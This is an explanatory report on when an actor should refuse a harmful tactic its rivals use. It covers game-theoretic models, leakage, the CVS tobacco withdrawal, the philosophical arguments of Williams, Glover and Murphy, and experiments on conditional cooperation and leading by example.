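# When to refuse a tactic that rivals use: commitment, coordination and costly signalling

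## What does it mean to refuse a tactic that rivals use?

Rivals in a long-running contest often have the same shortcut available, such as a weapon, a bribe, a ransom payment that frees one hostage and finances the next kidnapping, or a quicker but riskier way of developing a technology. Each rival gains by using it, but all of them would be better off if nobody did. When one rival gives it up and the rest carry on, the others may eventually start to follow, or they may simply take market share from the one that stopped. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have worked out a good deal about which outcome to expect.

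In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play a hundred rounds of the two-player game later known as the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, extended the analysis to any number of people who each face an either-or choice that affects all the others.

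Schelling opened with ice hockey. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, *Newsweek* looked into why players didn't wear helmets. Many believed that a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule. One said it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone do it. Another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he did not.

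### The terms

In this report, a *tactic* is a course of action that helps whoever uses it and harms the group, or risks harming it. Someone who stands up at a concert, for example, sees better but blocks the view of the people behind. That person is an *adopter* of the tactic, and anyone who stays seated is a *refuser*. A refuser who stays seated after the row in front has stood up is *holding a line*, which means continuing to refuse although at least one rival uses the tactic. The refusal is also *unilateral restraint* if there is no agreement that others will stay seated too.

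Refusers usually want to influence what the others do, and Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, offers a second group of terms for this. A *commitment* fixes one's own course of action in advance. For example, someone who dreads a dinner invitation can arrange a prior engagement and then truthfully say they cannot come. According to Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, a commitment works only if the other side can observe it and the person who makes it cannot reverse it. Awrey's announcement met only the first condition, because everyone heard it but he could go back on it the next evening and face nothing worse than a joke on local television.

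Threats and promises depend on what the other side does. "If you don't clean your room, you won't get dessert" is a *threat*, and "if you clean your room, you can have dessert" is a *promise*. Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits to one who complies. Schelling uses "threat" more narrowly, for an act that the threatener would rather not carry out when the time comes. In his sense, a landowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police, and would gladly do so, is giving a warning rather than a threat.

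Promises raise the same difficulty as threats of this narrower kind, since the person who makes one may later prefer not to carry it out. The "right" to be sued is therefore worth having, because a company that nobody could take to court would find it hard to borrow. Most promises are made in return for something, but Schelling also describes unilateral promises that benefit whoever makes them. Suppose a nation's rivals know it is about to acquire a weapon that would let it launch a surprise attack they could not answer. The nation may have good reason to renounce the weapon, if it can find any way to do so, because a frightened rival might otherwise strike while it still can.

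Finally, a *signal* is an act that reveals something the other side cannot see directly. A prospective tenant who shows the landlord a tax return gives better evidence of income than one who names a figure, because filing a false return is punishable by law. Signals of restraint work the same way when an insincere actor would lose too much by copying them.

### Five firms and a prisoner's dilemma

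Suppose five firms sell to the same customers, and each can either use a tactic, such as bribing the customers' purchasing staff, or refuse it. Refusing costs a firm 3 units of profit. Each refusal also makes the market a little healthier, which is worth 1 unit to each of the five firms, including the one that refused.

If all five adopt the tactic, each gets 0. If all five refuse, each pays 3, collects 5 and ends up with 2. A firm that refuses alone pays 3, collects only the 1 it created itself and ends up with −2. A firm that adopts while the other four refuse collects 4 and pays nothing.

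Suppose *m* of a firm's rivals refuse the tactic. The firm gets *m* if it adopts and *m* + 1 − 3, or *m* − 2, if it refuses. Adopting is better by 2 however many rivals refuse, so game theorists say that it *dominates* refusing. The same is true for every firm, so all five adopt and get 0, when each would have got 2 if all had refused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

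"All adopt" is also the only *equilibrium* of this game, meaning the only outcome in which no player can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome, as it is here. Schelling suggests reading the term as "potential equilibrium", since the payoffs don't specify who moves first, who can see whom or what custom people follow, and any of these may decide where a real group ends up.

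With more than two players, it also matters how many must refuse together for refusing to be worthwhile for them, even if nobody else joins. Schelling made this question central. In the five-firm example, two refusers get −1 each, while three get 3 − 3 = 0, the same as if everyone had adopted. Three is therefore the *break-even coalition*, the smallest number of refusers who do no worse together than if everyone adopted. (Schelling's own number, *k*, requires that the members actually gain, so it would be four, with each refuser getting 1.) When three firms refuse, the two adopters get 3 each, and any of the three refusers could raise its own payoff from 0 to 2 by adopting instead.

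Schelling's "coalition" includes everyone who ends up refusing, whether because of an enforceable contract, coercion or a golden rule. But it matters a great deal whether the members decide separately or as a bloc. If one owner held four of the five firms, that owner would compare 4 − 3 = 1 per firm with 0 and refuse, whatever the fifth firm did. The payoffs are the same as before, but the dilemma disappears because one decision now covers four firms.

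Outsiders can also leave a group no better off for refusing a tactic. In the five-firm example, an adopter benefits from the healthier market but doesn't use the tactic more in response. In Schelling's whaling example, if enough crews hunt without limit, restrained crews will be no better off for holding back, however many of them there are. He contrasts this with shipowners who jointly fund a lighthouse, where a group of a given size can cover the cost however many others use the light for free. A would-be refuser has to know which case its own resembles, and in particular how much of its restraint rivals will undo by doing more of the same thing. Economists call this share *leakage*.

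### The assurance version

The assumption that refusing has a fixed cost of 3 is often doubtful. A firm that stops paying bribes loses business only to rivals that still pay them, so it loses nothing by stopping if no rival pays. We can instead set the cost of refusing at 0.8 for each rival that adopts the tactic, and keep everything else the same.

| Other firms that refuse | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from refusing, fixed cost of 3 | Payoff from refusing, cost of 0.8 per adopting rival |
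|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

In the last column, a firm still prefers to adopt the tactic when two others refuse (2 against 1.4), but it prefers to refuse when three do (3.2 against 3). With four, the advantage of refusing grows to a full unit. Three is the *tipping threshold*, the number of refusers at which refusing becomes the best choice for each of the rest.

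There are now two equilibria. If all firms adopt the tactic, a firm that changes course alone drops from 0 to −2.2, so none does. If all refuse, a firm that changes course alone drops from 5 to 4, so again none does. Every firm is far better off when all refuse, and once they have reached that state, it needs no enforcement. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, a name that goes back to Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, or a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. The essay *The Stag Hunt* gives a version in which two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 2.

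The first few steps are the obstacle. A firm that refuses alone does slightly worse than it would have done in the prisoner's dilemma. Three firms that refuse together earn 1.4 each, up from 0, but each could get 2 by going back to the tactic while the other two held on. Once a fourth firm joins, each refuser sees three others refusing and prefers to stay. Schelling suggests that coercion may be unnecessary in such cases. It may be enough for everybody to expect everybody else to make the better choice, and plain communication can sometimes create that expectation. People who have settled into the worse equilibrium are harder to shift, since each waits for the others. Experimenters have measured how large a determined minority has to be before it moves a real group.

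The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are closely related. Schelling describes the many-player prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game with too few people in it. The advantage of refusing grows as more people refuse, but there are too few people for refusing to become the better choice. Visibility can also change which game people are in. A person may want to carry a gun if everyone else does and be happy to go unarmed if nobody does, which is the assurance pattern. Whether the guns are visible can change the risks of carrying one, and this might turn the situation into a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody can ban the weapons.

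The hockey players seem to have been in both games. A player who thinks a helmet slows him down has a reason not to wear one no matter how many others do, while a player who fears ridicule loses his reason once helmets are common. The *Newsweek* interviews do not show which motive was stronger. A campaign to persuade players one at a time would have been much more likely to overcome the fear of ridicule.

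### Chicken

The third game is *Chicken*, in which each player wants somebody to hold back but prefers that it be somebody else. The name comes from two drivers who race towards each other. Each would rather swerve than crash, but would prefer that the other swerved. Schelling points out that if one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and lets the other see it, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

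The five firms' choice becomes a game of chicken if the fixed cost is again 3 and the tactic ruins the market when nobody refuses, so that every firm loses 3. A firm that expects all its rivals to adopt now does better by refusing, because it loses 2 instead of 3. One refusal is enough to protect the market, so once a firm refuses, each of the other four gets 1 by adopting and −1 by also refusing. The stable outcome has exactly one refuser, and each firm would prefer that another firm refuse.

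Schelling found a similar pattern in his many-player dilemma. When two equal blocs make the decisions, some payoffs make each bloc want to do the opposite of the other, and the bloc that adopts the tactic is better off. A contest that looks like a prisoner's dilemma between individuals can therefore become a game of chicken between alliances.

A lone refusal has different effects in each of these games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the refuser loses 2, its four rivals gain 1 each, and they have as much reason to adopt the tactic as before. In the assurance game, the refuser loses 2.2, but its refusal could lead others to refuse, and after two more refusals the rest would want to follow. A refuser in that game should be as visible as possible, and a commitment it cannot reverse reassures the others.

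In chicken, that advice is disastrous for the refuser. A firm that publicly binds itself to refuse shows its rivals that they can go on adopting the tactic at no risk. The advantage goes to whichever firm first binds itself to adopt. Refusing may still be right, because somebody has to and the alternative is ruin, but the firm should not expect its rivals to follow. So before asking whether a refusal will inspire others, one has to ask whether they are waiting for reassurance that others will refuse too, or for somebody else to bear the loss.

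### How holding a line could pay

There are four ways an actor could gain from refusing a tactic its rivals use, or at least justify what it loses by refusing.

The *direct effect* of a refusal is the good it does if nobody reacts to it. In the five-firm example, a firm that refuses alone gains 1 from this effect, which is less than the cost of 3. The group as a whole gains 5, so a firm that cared about its rivals' profits as much as its own would refuse. A purely selfish firm would also refuse if the cost fell below 1.

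*Imitation* can add to this. In the assurance version, if one firm's refusal leads two others to refuse, refusal becomes the best choice for the remaining two, and the first firm's payoff rises from −2.2 towards 5. In the prisoner's dilemma, imitators help the first firm as much as they help one another, but each of them always has a reason to stop refusing.

Rivals take time to imitate a refusal, so the value of being imitated depends on how much the refuser cares about later payoffs. The *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the refuser gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At 0.9, a gain of 100 next year counts as 90 today, and the same gain a year later as 81. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash noted in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that this weight can also be read as the chance that the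 game continues. In the fixed-cost game, a firm might refuse alone for one year and lose 2, then earn 2 every year after that because all its rivals refuse as well. If the rivals do follow and keep refusing, the firm breaks even with a discount factor of 0.5 and gains 16 in today's terms with a factor of 0.9.

*Reputation* can benefit a refuser in later dealings even if its current rivals never change. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in future accident claims. He explains much of what people call trust in the same way. Someone who expects to deal with a partner repeatedly would lose more by cheating than they could gain on any one occasion. A firm that visibly turns down bribes may make up for lost sales by attracting lenders, partners or recruits,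 provided that they notice and care.

A firm may also refuse for *reasons that do not depend on results*. Some people will not pay a bribe because they think it wrong, and would still think so if they knew that every competitor would go on paying. The payoff table does not include this motive. Schelling concedes in a footnote that when people choose the dominated option, all things considered, they are considering some things "of a different character" from what his curves represent. A firm with such a reason can decide without forecasting what its rivals will do. It must still be able to absorb the loss of 2 each time, and its owners, staff and creditors, who may not share the reason, will want to know how long the losses will continue.

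## Does a refusal do any good if nobody follows?

If no rival will ever stop using the tactic, the refuser can't hope to be imitated, and a good reputation with lenders or recruits would be a bonus at best. The remaining reasons to refuse are the direct effect of refusing and any reasons that don't depend on results. The direct effect is often smaller than it looks, because rivals can use the tactic more without changing their policy.

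### Leakage

A firm sells 100 units a year of a harmful product and decides to stop. Its rivals then sell 70 units more than before, so total sales fall by only 30. Leakage is 70%, and

net effect = own restraint × (1 − leakage) = 100 × (1 − 0.7) = 30.

If the firm gave up 300 in profit, it paid 3 for each unit it withdrew but 10 for each unit that buyers went without. The true cost per unit is the apparent cost divided by (1 − leakage). This is twice the apparent cost when leakage is 50%, more than three times at 70% and ten times at 90%.

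The 70 units come from an ordinary change in price. When the firm leaves, the product becomes scarcer and its price rises, so rivals supply more and some buyers drop out. Suppose each extra cent adds 7 units of supply from rivals and removes 3 units of demand. The price must then rise by 10 cents to close the gap of 100 units. Rivals supply 70 of those units, so leakage is 7 ÷ (7 + 3), or 70%. Leakage is high where rivals have spare capacity and buyers will pay almost anything, and low where rivals cannot easily expand or buyers can easily do without the product.

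Counting units understates leakage if the rivals' product is more harmful. If each of their 70 extra units does one and a half times as much harm as one of the firm's, together they do as much harm as 105 of the firm's units. Leakage measured in harm is then 105%, so the refusal has slightly increased total harm.

### When one side's restraint makes the other's less worthwhile

When one actor refuses a tactic, its rivals may use it more, less or just as much as before. Economists call two actors' restraint *strategic substitutes* if more restraint by one makes restraint less worthwhile for the other, and *strategic complements* if it makes restraint more worthwhile. Refusals are complements in the assurance game and substitutes in chicken. They are neither in the five-firm prisoner's dilemma, because adopting the tactic leaves a firm better off by 2 whatever the others do. Those firms could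 only adopt the tactic or refuse it, but most real tactics can be used in varying amounts, so a rival that would never give one up can still use more or less of it.

The economist Michael Hoel studied this question for pollution that crosses borders in *Global environmental problems* (1991). Campaigners often urge a country to cut its emissions further than its own interest requires, partly to set a good example. Hoel asked how other countries would respond if they kept pursuing their own interests.

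In an invented example, countries A and B have together cut *R* units of emissions. One further unit is worth 18 − *R* to each country, so cuts become less valuable as the air gets cleaner. A further unit costs B the number of units B has already cut, and costs A four times the number A has already cut. If each country considers only its own benefits and costs, A cuts 2 units and B cuts 8, because another unit would then be worth 8 to either country and cost either country 8.

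Suppose that A, for reasons of conscience, cuts 4 instead of 2. Because the air is now cleaner, B's eighth unit is no longer worth its cost, so B cuts 7 instead of 8. The total cut rises from 10 to 11, so B's response offsets half of A's extra cut. This is the milder of Hoel's results, in which total emissions fall, but by less than the unilateral cut.

His more troubling result is that committing to a cut early can increase pollution if the countries later negotiate. Suppose A and B follow a standard bargaining rule that goes back to John Nash and choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, each measured against what that country would get if the talks failed. If A has made no early cut, they agree that A will cut 3.1 and B will cut 9.5, a total of 12.6. But if A has already bound itself to cut 4 even without a deal, B has less to fear from failed talks and can hold out for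 better terms. They then agree on 4.4 from A and 8.1 from B, a total of 12.5, so pollution is slightly higher and A bears much more of the cost.

This result depends on three assumptions. First, cutting is more expensive for A, so a deal that shifts the work towards A achieves less overall. If the two countries had identical costs, A's early cut would slightly increase the agreed total. Second, the countries cannot pay each other. If they could, they would agree on a total of 12.9 whether or not A had moved first, and A's early cut would affect only who paid whom. Third, A's promise has to hold even if the talks break down, since otherwise B gains nothing from it.

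Hoel concluded that it might not be sensible for environmental groups to press their government to cut emissions on its own. Later economists changed his assumptions and got different answers. Zagonari (1998), in *International Pollution Problems*, noted that Hoel's framework is static, so nothing in it changes over time. Brandt (2013) assumed that other countries do not know how much damage the pollution does. A costly cut can then be credible evidence that the damage is high, and if the other countries believe it, they cut more and total emissions fall.

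Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, accounted for international trade and divided a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into three effects. The country may free ride on the cleaner air. It may produce more of the polluting goods that others stop making, the usual meaning of carbon leakage. And its income may change, which alters how much it will pay for a clean environment. The income effect can outweigh the other two, so even a self-interested country may respond to foreign cuts with cuts of its own.

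### Carbon and cigarettes

Real leakage rates for carbon seem to be well below the 50% in the invented example. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies and found a typical range of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. At the average rate, a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes still lowers the global total by 86 tonnes. These figures come mostly from simulations of trade and fuel markets that hold other governments' climate policies fixed. They therefore leave out Hoel's concern that a government may relax its own efforts because another has done more.

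The evidence on cigarettes is more direct. On 3 September 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 shops. Tobacco had brought in about $2 billion a year in sales, according to Fortune (2015). Customers could still buy cigarettes at petrol stations, supermarkets and rival pharmacies, so if leakage is ever total, one would expect it to be total here.

Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, first looked at a panel of households that scan and report everything they buy. In the three months before CVS stopped selling tobacco, 8,952 of these households bought cigarettes. The researchers followed them for a year and counted a household as having stopped buying cigarettes if it bought none for six months.

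| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Households | Stopped buying |
|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 19% |

The CVS-only households bought fewer cigarettes to begin with, which probably made it easier for them to stop. After adjustment for this and for differences such as income and education, they were 38% more likely to stop than households that had never bought cigarettes at CVS, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 81%. Households that also used other shops were no more likely to stop than anyone else. We would expect this pattern if the inconvenience of finding a new shop mainly explained the difference.

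Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail market with Colorado, Oregon and Washington, which had no CVS pharmacies. There was no immediate change when the cigarettes disappeared. Over the next eight months, however, purchases in the CVS states fell relative to the other three, by about 5 packs per smoker in total. That comes to 95 million packs, which the researchers put at 1% of sales. (The percentage looks too low. If 5 packs were only 1% of purchases, the average smoker would have been buying well over a pack a day, whereas households in the panel reported about ten packs a month.)

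I trust the direction of these results more than their size. CVS employed all the researchers and paid for the study. It also launched a large campaign to help people quit on the day it stopped selling cigarettes, so nobody can separate the effect of ending sales from that of the campaign. And a household that stops reporting cigarette purchases may still smoke. Still, the evidence suggests that leakage was below 100%, even for a product on sale in almost every neighbourhood.

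CVS could also afford to stop selling tobacco. Its earnings rose despite the lost sales because its separate business of managing prescription benefits made up for them, according to AJMC's *CVS Taking Tobacco From Stores Prompted Quit Attempts, Sales of Cigarettes Dropped*. The decision would have been much harder for a corner shop that depended on cigarette sales.

### George and the weapons laboratory

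"Someone else will sell them anyway" was partly false for CVS. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined a case in which such a claim is entirely true. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his children are small, and the strain of his wife's job is harming the family. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such warfare, but the colleague replies that if he refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

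Measured in harm, leakage here is above 100%, so a utilitarian, who wants the outcome that is best overall for everyone, will tell George to take the job. Williams traces this advice to what he calls *negative responsibility*, the idea that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do myself. Anyone who cares only about outcomes has to accept this idea, since the weapons are equally dangerous whoever develops them.

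Williams did not think that indirect effects could justify George's refusal on utilitarian grounds. George might feel terrible in the job, but if taking it is right, a consistent utilitarian has to regard his guilt as irrational and give it little weight. George is also not prominent enough for his example to influence anyone, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

Williams's own defence of George rests on *commitments*, the causes, people and pursuits around which somebody builds a life. He argues that it is absurd to expect George to set aside a commitment whenever other people's plans change which action would have the best overall result. George's decisions would then depend only on what best served everyone's aims in total. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he literally means George's wholeness as a person who acts from his own convictions.

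Integrity doesn't settle every case, even for Williams. He also describes Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George but probably right that Jim should shoot. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, argues that Williams intended the two stories to show what accepting utilitarianism would do to a person's relationship with their own commitments, not to serve as counterexamples.

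I think the best reply to Williams starts from George's own commitments. Williams includes the abolition of chemical and biological warfare in his list of causes that can shape a life. In the story, George avoids working on the weapons, but his refusal sets that cause back because they arrive sooner. Venkatesh also reports the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford's reply that any plausible morality will require people to put their commitments aside in an emergency.

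Williams could answer that opposing something includes not doing it oneself, and that the other chemist would be responsible for their own work. This seems persuasive when the difference between the two outcomes is modest, as it may be with two junior researchers. It becomes less persuasive as the difference grows, which is presumably why Williams conceded the case of Jim. A company would also find the argument harder to use, because its directors are risking other people's money and jobs on a conviction those people may not share.

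### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) also addressed this problem in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, but he started from consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results. He asked how many convenient excuses this view obliged him to accept.

One such excuse is that my contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, we should assign each person a share of the total harm, which he calls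 the *principle of divisibility*. If a hundred acts like mine together cause noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it.

That principle does not help with the weapons job, where the total is the same whether I take part or not. Philosophers call this defence of taking part the *replaceability* argument. In Glover's day, people used it to defend British arms sales to South Africa, and he observes that a hired killer could use it equally well, since somebody else would always take the work.

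Glover does not think the familiar retort "what if everyone did that?" succeeds. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that we have to describe the action fully, including what other people will do. If every scientist took a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take, nothing would change. Leaving out other people's behaviour can give us disastrous advice. A country might disarm because it would be good if everyone did, and then be destroyed because nobody else had.

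Glover puts more weight on side effects. The scientist who refuses can look for useful work instead, while the person who replaces him might not have looked for useful work anyway. A refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and the refuser can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and working slowly is also risky, because it requires constant deception and few people can confine a habit of deceit to one part of their lives. More generally, Glover thinks that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

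These considerations will often justify refusing, but Glover admits that they won't always. If a scientist has no influence, a large family and no prospect of other work, it may be better on balance to take the job. He thinks that someone who refuses anyway, just to avoid being the one who does it, is keeping their own hands clean in a way that will probably harm other people. We may admire such a person's character, he says, and still believe that the decision was wrong.

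The hired killer seems to me the most serious difficulty for this view. Suppose a killer has no influence, needs the money and knows that an equally efficient colleague will do the job tomorrow if he declines. Glover can condemn him only if the side effects of his taking the job happen to be bad enough. Most people think the killing would be wrong whatever its side effects, because of what the killer does to the victim. If they are right, replaceability is at best an excuse for lesser wrongs, and anyone who relies on it has to explain why the tactic is one of them.

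A related objection concerns fairness. Glover says that a person who stops helping to push a car is unfair to the others because they have to push harder, but that a person who skips an election their party is sure to win burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, replies that people who care about fairness think it wrong not to do one's part even when this adds to nobody else's burden.

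### When others don't do their share

A duty to do one's part leaves open how large that part is when others do nothing. Suppose ten people could each give 100 to raise the 1,000 that a village needs, and five of them give nothing. If the other five must bring about the best result, each may now have to give 200. In *The demands of beneficence* (1993), the philosopher Liam Murphy argues that this is too much. His *compliance condition* is that a duty to do good should not become more demanding because we expect fewer people to fulfil it, so each of the five still owes only 100. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy argues that the real problem with utilitarianism is that it is unfair in this way to the people who comply, not that it demands so much.

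But the villagers are not to blame for the missing money either. The Philosophy, et cetera blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) argues that if it is unfair for us to suffer because of other people's failings, it is also unfair for those in need, who would suffer far more. This seems right to me, at least where making up the shortfall is cheap. Murphy's limit is more attractive where the shortfall is expensive to cover, or where the people who hold back are counting on others to pay.

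Whether to refuse a tactic depends a great deal on how the loss from refusing changes when rivals don't refuse. In the five-firm prisoner's dilemma, the loss is the same whatever rivals do, so a firm could not use the compliance condition as an excuse. In the assurance version, a firm gains 1 by refusing if everyone else refuses, but loses 2.2 if nobody else does. A firm that refused alone in that version could fairly complain that its rivals had made its duty more burdensome.

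But Murphy's condition limits duties to help, and many refusals are ways of avoiding harm. A firm that stops paying bribes stops corrupting the people it deals with, and doesn't take on its competitors' share of a common task. It could appeal to Murphy if asked to make up for its rivals' bribes as well, perhaps by paying for investigators, but not to justify paying its own. Refusing to sell cigarettes is harder to classify. A pharmacist who thinks that selling them harms customers has a reason to stop regardless of what other shops do, while one who thinks that adults may buy what they like will see stopping as a kind of charity and may reasonably ask why other shops aren't contributing.

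## When does one refusal bring others along?

In the assurance version of the five-firm example, a firm wants to refuse the tactic only if enough of its rivals do. Its choice therefore depends on how many rivals it expects to refuse, and knowing that one certainly will changes that expectation.

### The tipping calculation

If *m* rivals refuse, a firm gets *m* by adopting and *m* + 1 − 0.8 × (4 − *m*), or 1.8*m* − 2.2, by refusing. The advantage of refusing is the difference:

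(1.8*m* − 2.2) − *m* = 0.8*m* − 2.2.

Refusing pays once *m* reaches the tipping threshold of three, but a firm usually has to decide before it knows *m*. If it thinks each of its four rivals will refuse with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* refusals. Each refusal adds the same 0.8, so only the expected number matters, and refusing pays on average if 0.8 × 4*p* is at least 2.2. That requires a *p* of at least 2.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 0.69.

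If one rival commits to refusing, the firm expects 1 + 3*p* refusals and will refuse if 0.8 + 2.4*p* is at least 2.2. The lowest sufficient *p* falls to 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or 0.58. With two committed rivals, the condition is 1.6 + 1.6*p* ≥ 2.2, and the lowest sufficient *p* is 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 0.375. Three committed rivals contribute 2.4, so the firm refuses even if it is sure that the fourth won't.

| Committed rivals | Refusals the firm expects | Lowest *p* at which refusing pays |
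|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4*p* | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 + 3*p* | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2 + 2*p* | 0.375 |
| 3 | 3 + *p* | 0 |

The effect of one commitment depends on how optimistic the other firms already were. If they all put *p* at 0.6, none would refuse before the commitment and all would refuse after it. At 0.5, the first commitment changes nothing, but a second leads all the others to refuse. At 0.2, it takes three commitments. Each firm can also work out that its rivals now need less optimism to refuse, which is a reason to raise its own estimate of *p*.

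The first firm to refuse ends up with 5 if all the others follow and −2.2 if none do, compared with the 0 it gets while all five adopt. If those are the only two outcomes, refusing first is worth the risk when the chance that the others follow is at least 2.2 ÷ 7.2, or about 31%. A firm can therefore reasonably refuse first even if it thinks the others probably won't follow.

In the prisoner's dilemma version, the same committed firms don't lead any other firm to refuse. Refusing leaves a firm worse off by 2 whatever *m* is, so neither *p* nor the number of commitments affects its choice.

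### People who match what others do

That conclusion assumes that players care only about their own payoff. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested this assumption on 44 University of Zurich students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token put in. Giving a token therefore cost the giver a net 0.6 tokens and earned the group 1.6, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma in terms of money.

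The students first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, a die roll determined whose table would count, and the other three members' first choices were used. Everyone played only once, so nobody could profit from looking cooperative.

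A selfish player would enter zero on every line, and 13 of the 44 students did. Half the students were what economists call *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when the others gave more. Another six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then cut them back. The money payoffs made the game a dilemma, but the conditional cooperators' preferences made it something like an assurance game for them.

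Most of the conditional cooperators still gave somewhat less than the others did. Only four matched the others exactly, and just 12% of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the average they responded to. Fischbacher and his colleagues suggest that this bias, together with the free riders, explains why contributions fall in almost all repeated experiments of this kind. If everybody gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 10 tokens each fall to about 6 after five rounds and 3.5 after ten.

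A single committed giver can stop the slide in this invented group. If one member always gives 20 tokens and the other three keep to their 90% rule, those three settle at 15 each. The committed giver then earns 0.4 × 65 = 26, more than the 20 each would keep if nobody gave. But if a free rider replaces one of the three, the remaining two settle at about 8.6 each, and the committed giver earns only 14.9. If 30% of people are free riders, three companions picked at random will include no free riders about one time in three.

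The Zurich sample was tiny, but larger ones have given similar shares. A 2018 meta-study by Thöni and Volk, based on 7,107 observations from tables of this kind, found 61% conditional cooperators and 19% free riders. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses those figures as a benchmark and reports 58% and 14% among 2,938 participants. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the paper sorts people by their first contribution, made before they had seen anyone else's.

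The pattern is less clear outside universities. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), which covers 134 Honduran villages, 48% of players were conditional cooperators and only 8.5% were free riders, but 40% responded weakly to others or moved in the opposite direction. Groups with more free riders were more likely to settle into lasting low cooperation. Part of that link may come from the classification itself, since players' types were based on how they played.

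### What separates a leader from a victim

Rivals may also hold back because they don't know whether refusing is worthwhile. Someone who does know could tell them, but a person who wants followers has a reason to exaggerate. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) asked how such a person can persuade rational people to follow her. In his model, one member of a team knows how much the team's effort will produce. Her colleagues discount what she says because she would like them to work hard in any case. But if they see her work hard first, they can infer that the project is worthwhile, because effort is a burden she would not take on for a worthless one.

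In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) tested this idea with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each round, a leader and a follower could each take a safe 40 pence or make a contribution that paid both players the same amount, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. At 60, contributing left the contributor 20 pence better off, and at 0 it helped nobody. At 30, the pair faced a prisoner's dilemma, because a contributor lost 10 pence while the partner gained 30.

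The leader always knew the amount. The experimenters varied whether the follower knew it too, and whether the follower saw the leader's choice before making their own. Each combination had four sessions of 12 students, who played 18 rounds with changing partners. The table gives average contributions per session, out of a possible 216.

| | Leader's choice hidden | Leader's choice visible |
|---|---|---|
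| Follower does not know the amount | 76.75 | 117.25 |
| Follower knows the amount | 86.5 | 80.75 |

Visible leadership raised contributions by about half when followers were uninformed, and made no significant difference when they knew what the leader knew.

In the 30-pence rounds, a leader who contributed gave up 10 pence and got 30 back if this brought in a follower who would otherwise have stayed out. Contributing therefore paid, on average, if it raised the follower's chance of contributing by more than 33 percentage points. Among uninformed followers, it raised that chance by 73 points, and leaders contributed 75% of the time when followers could see them, against 15% when they could not. Among informed followers, the chance rose from zero to exactly a third, so a leader could expect only to break even, and 27% of leaders contributed.

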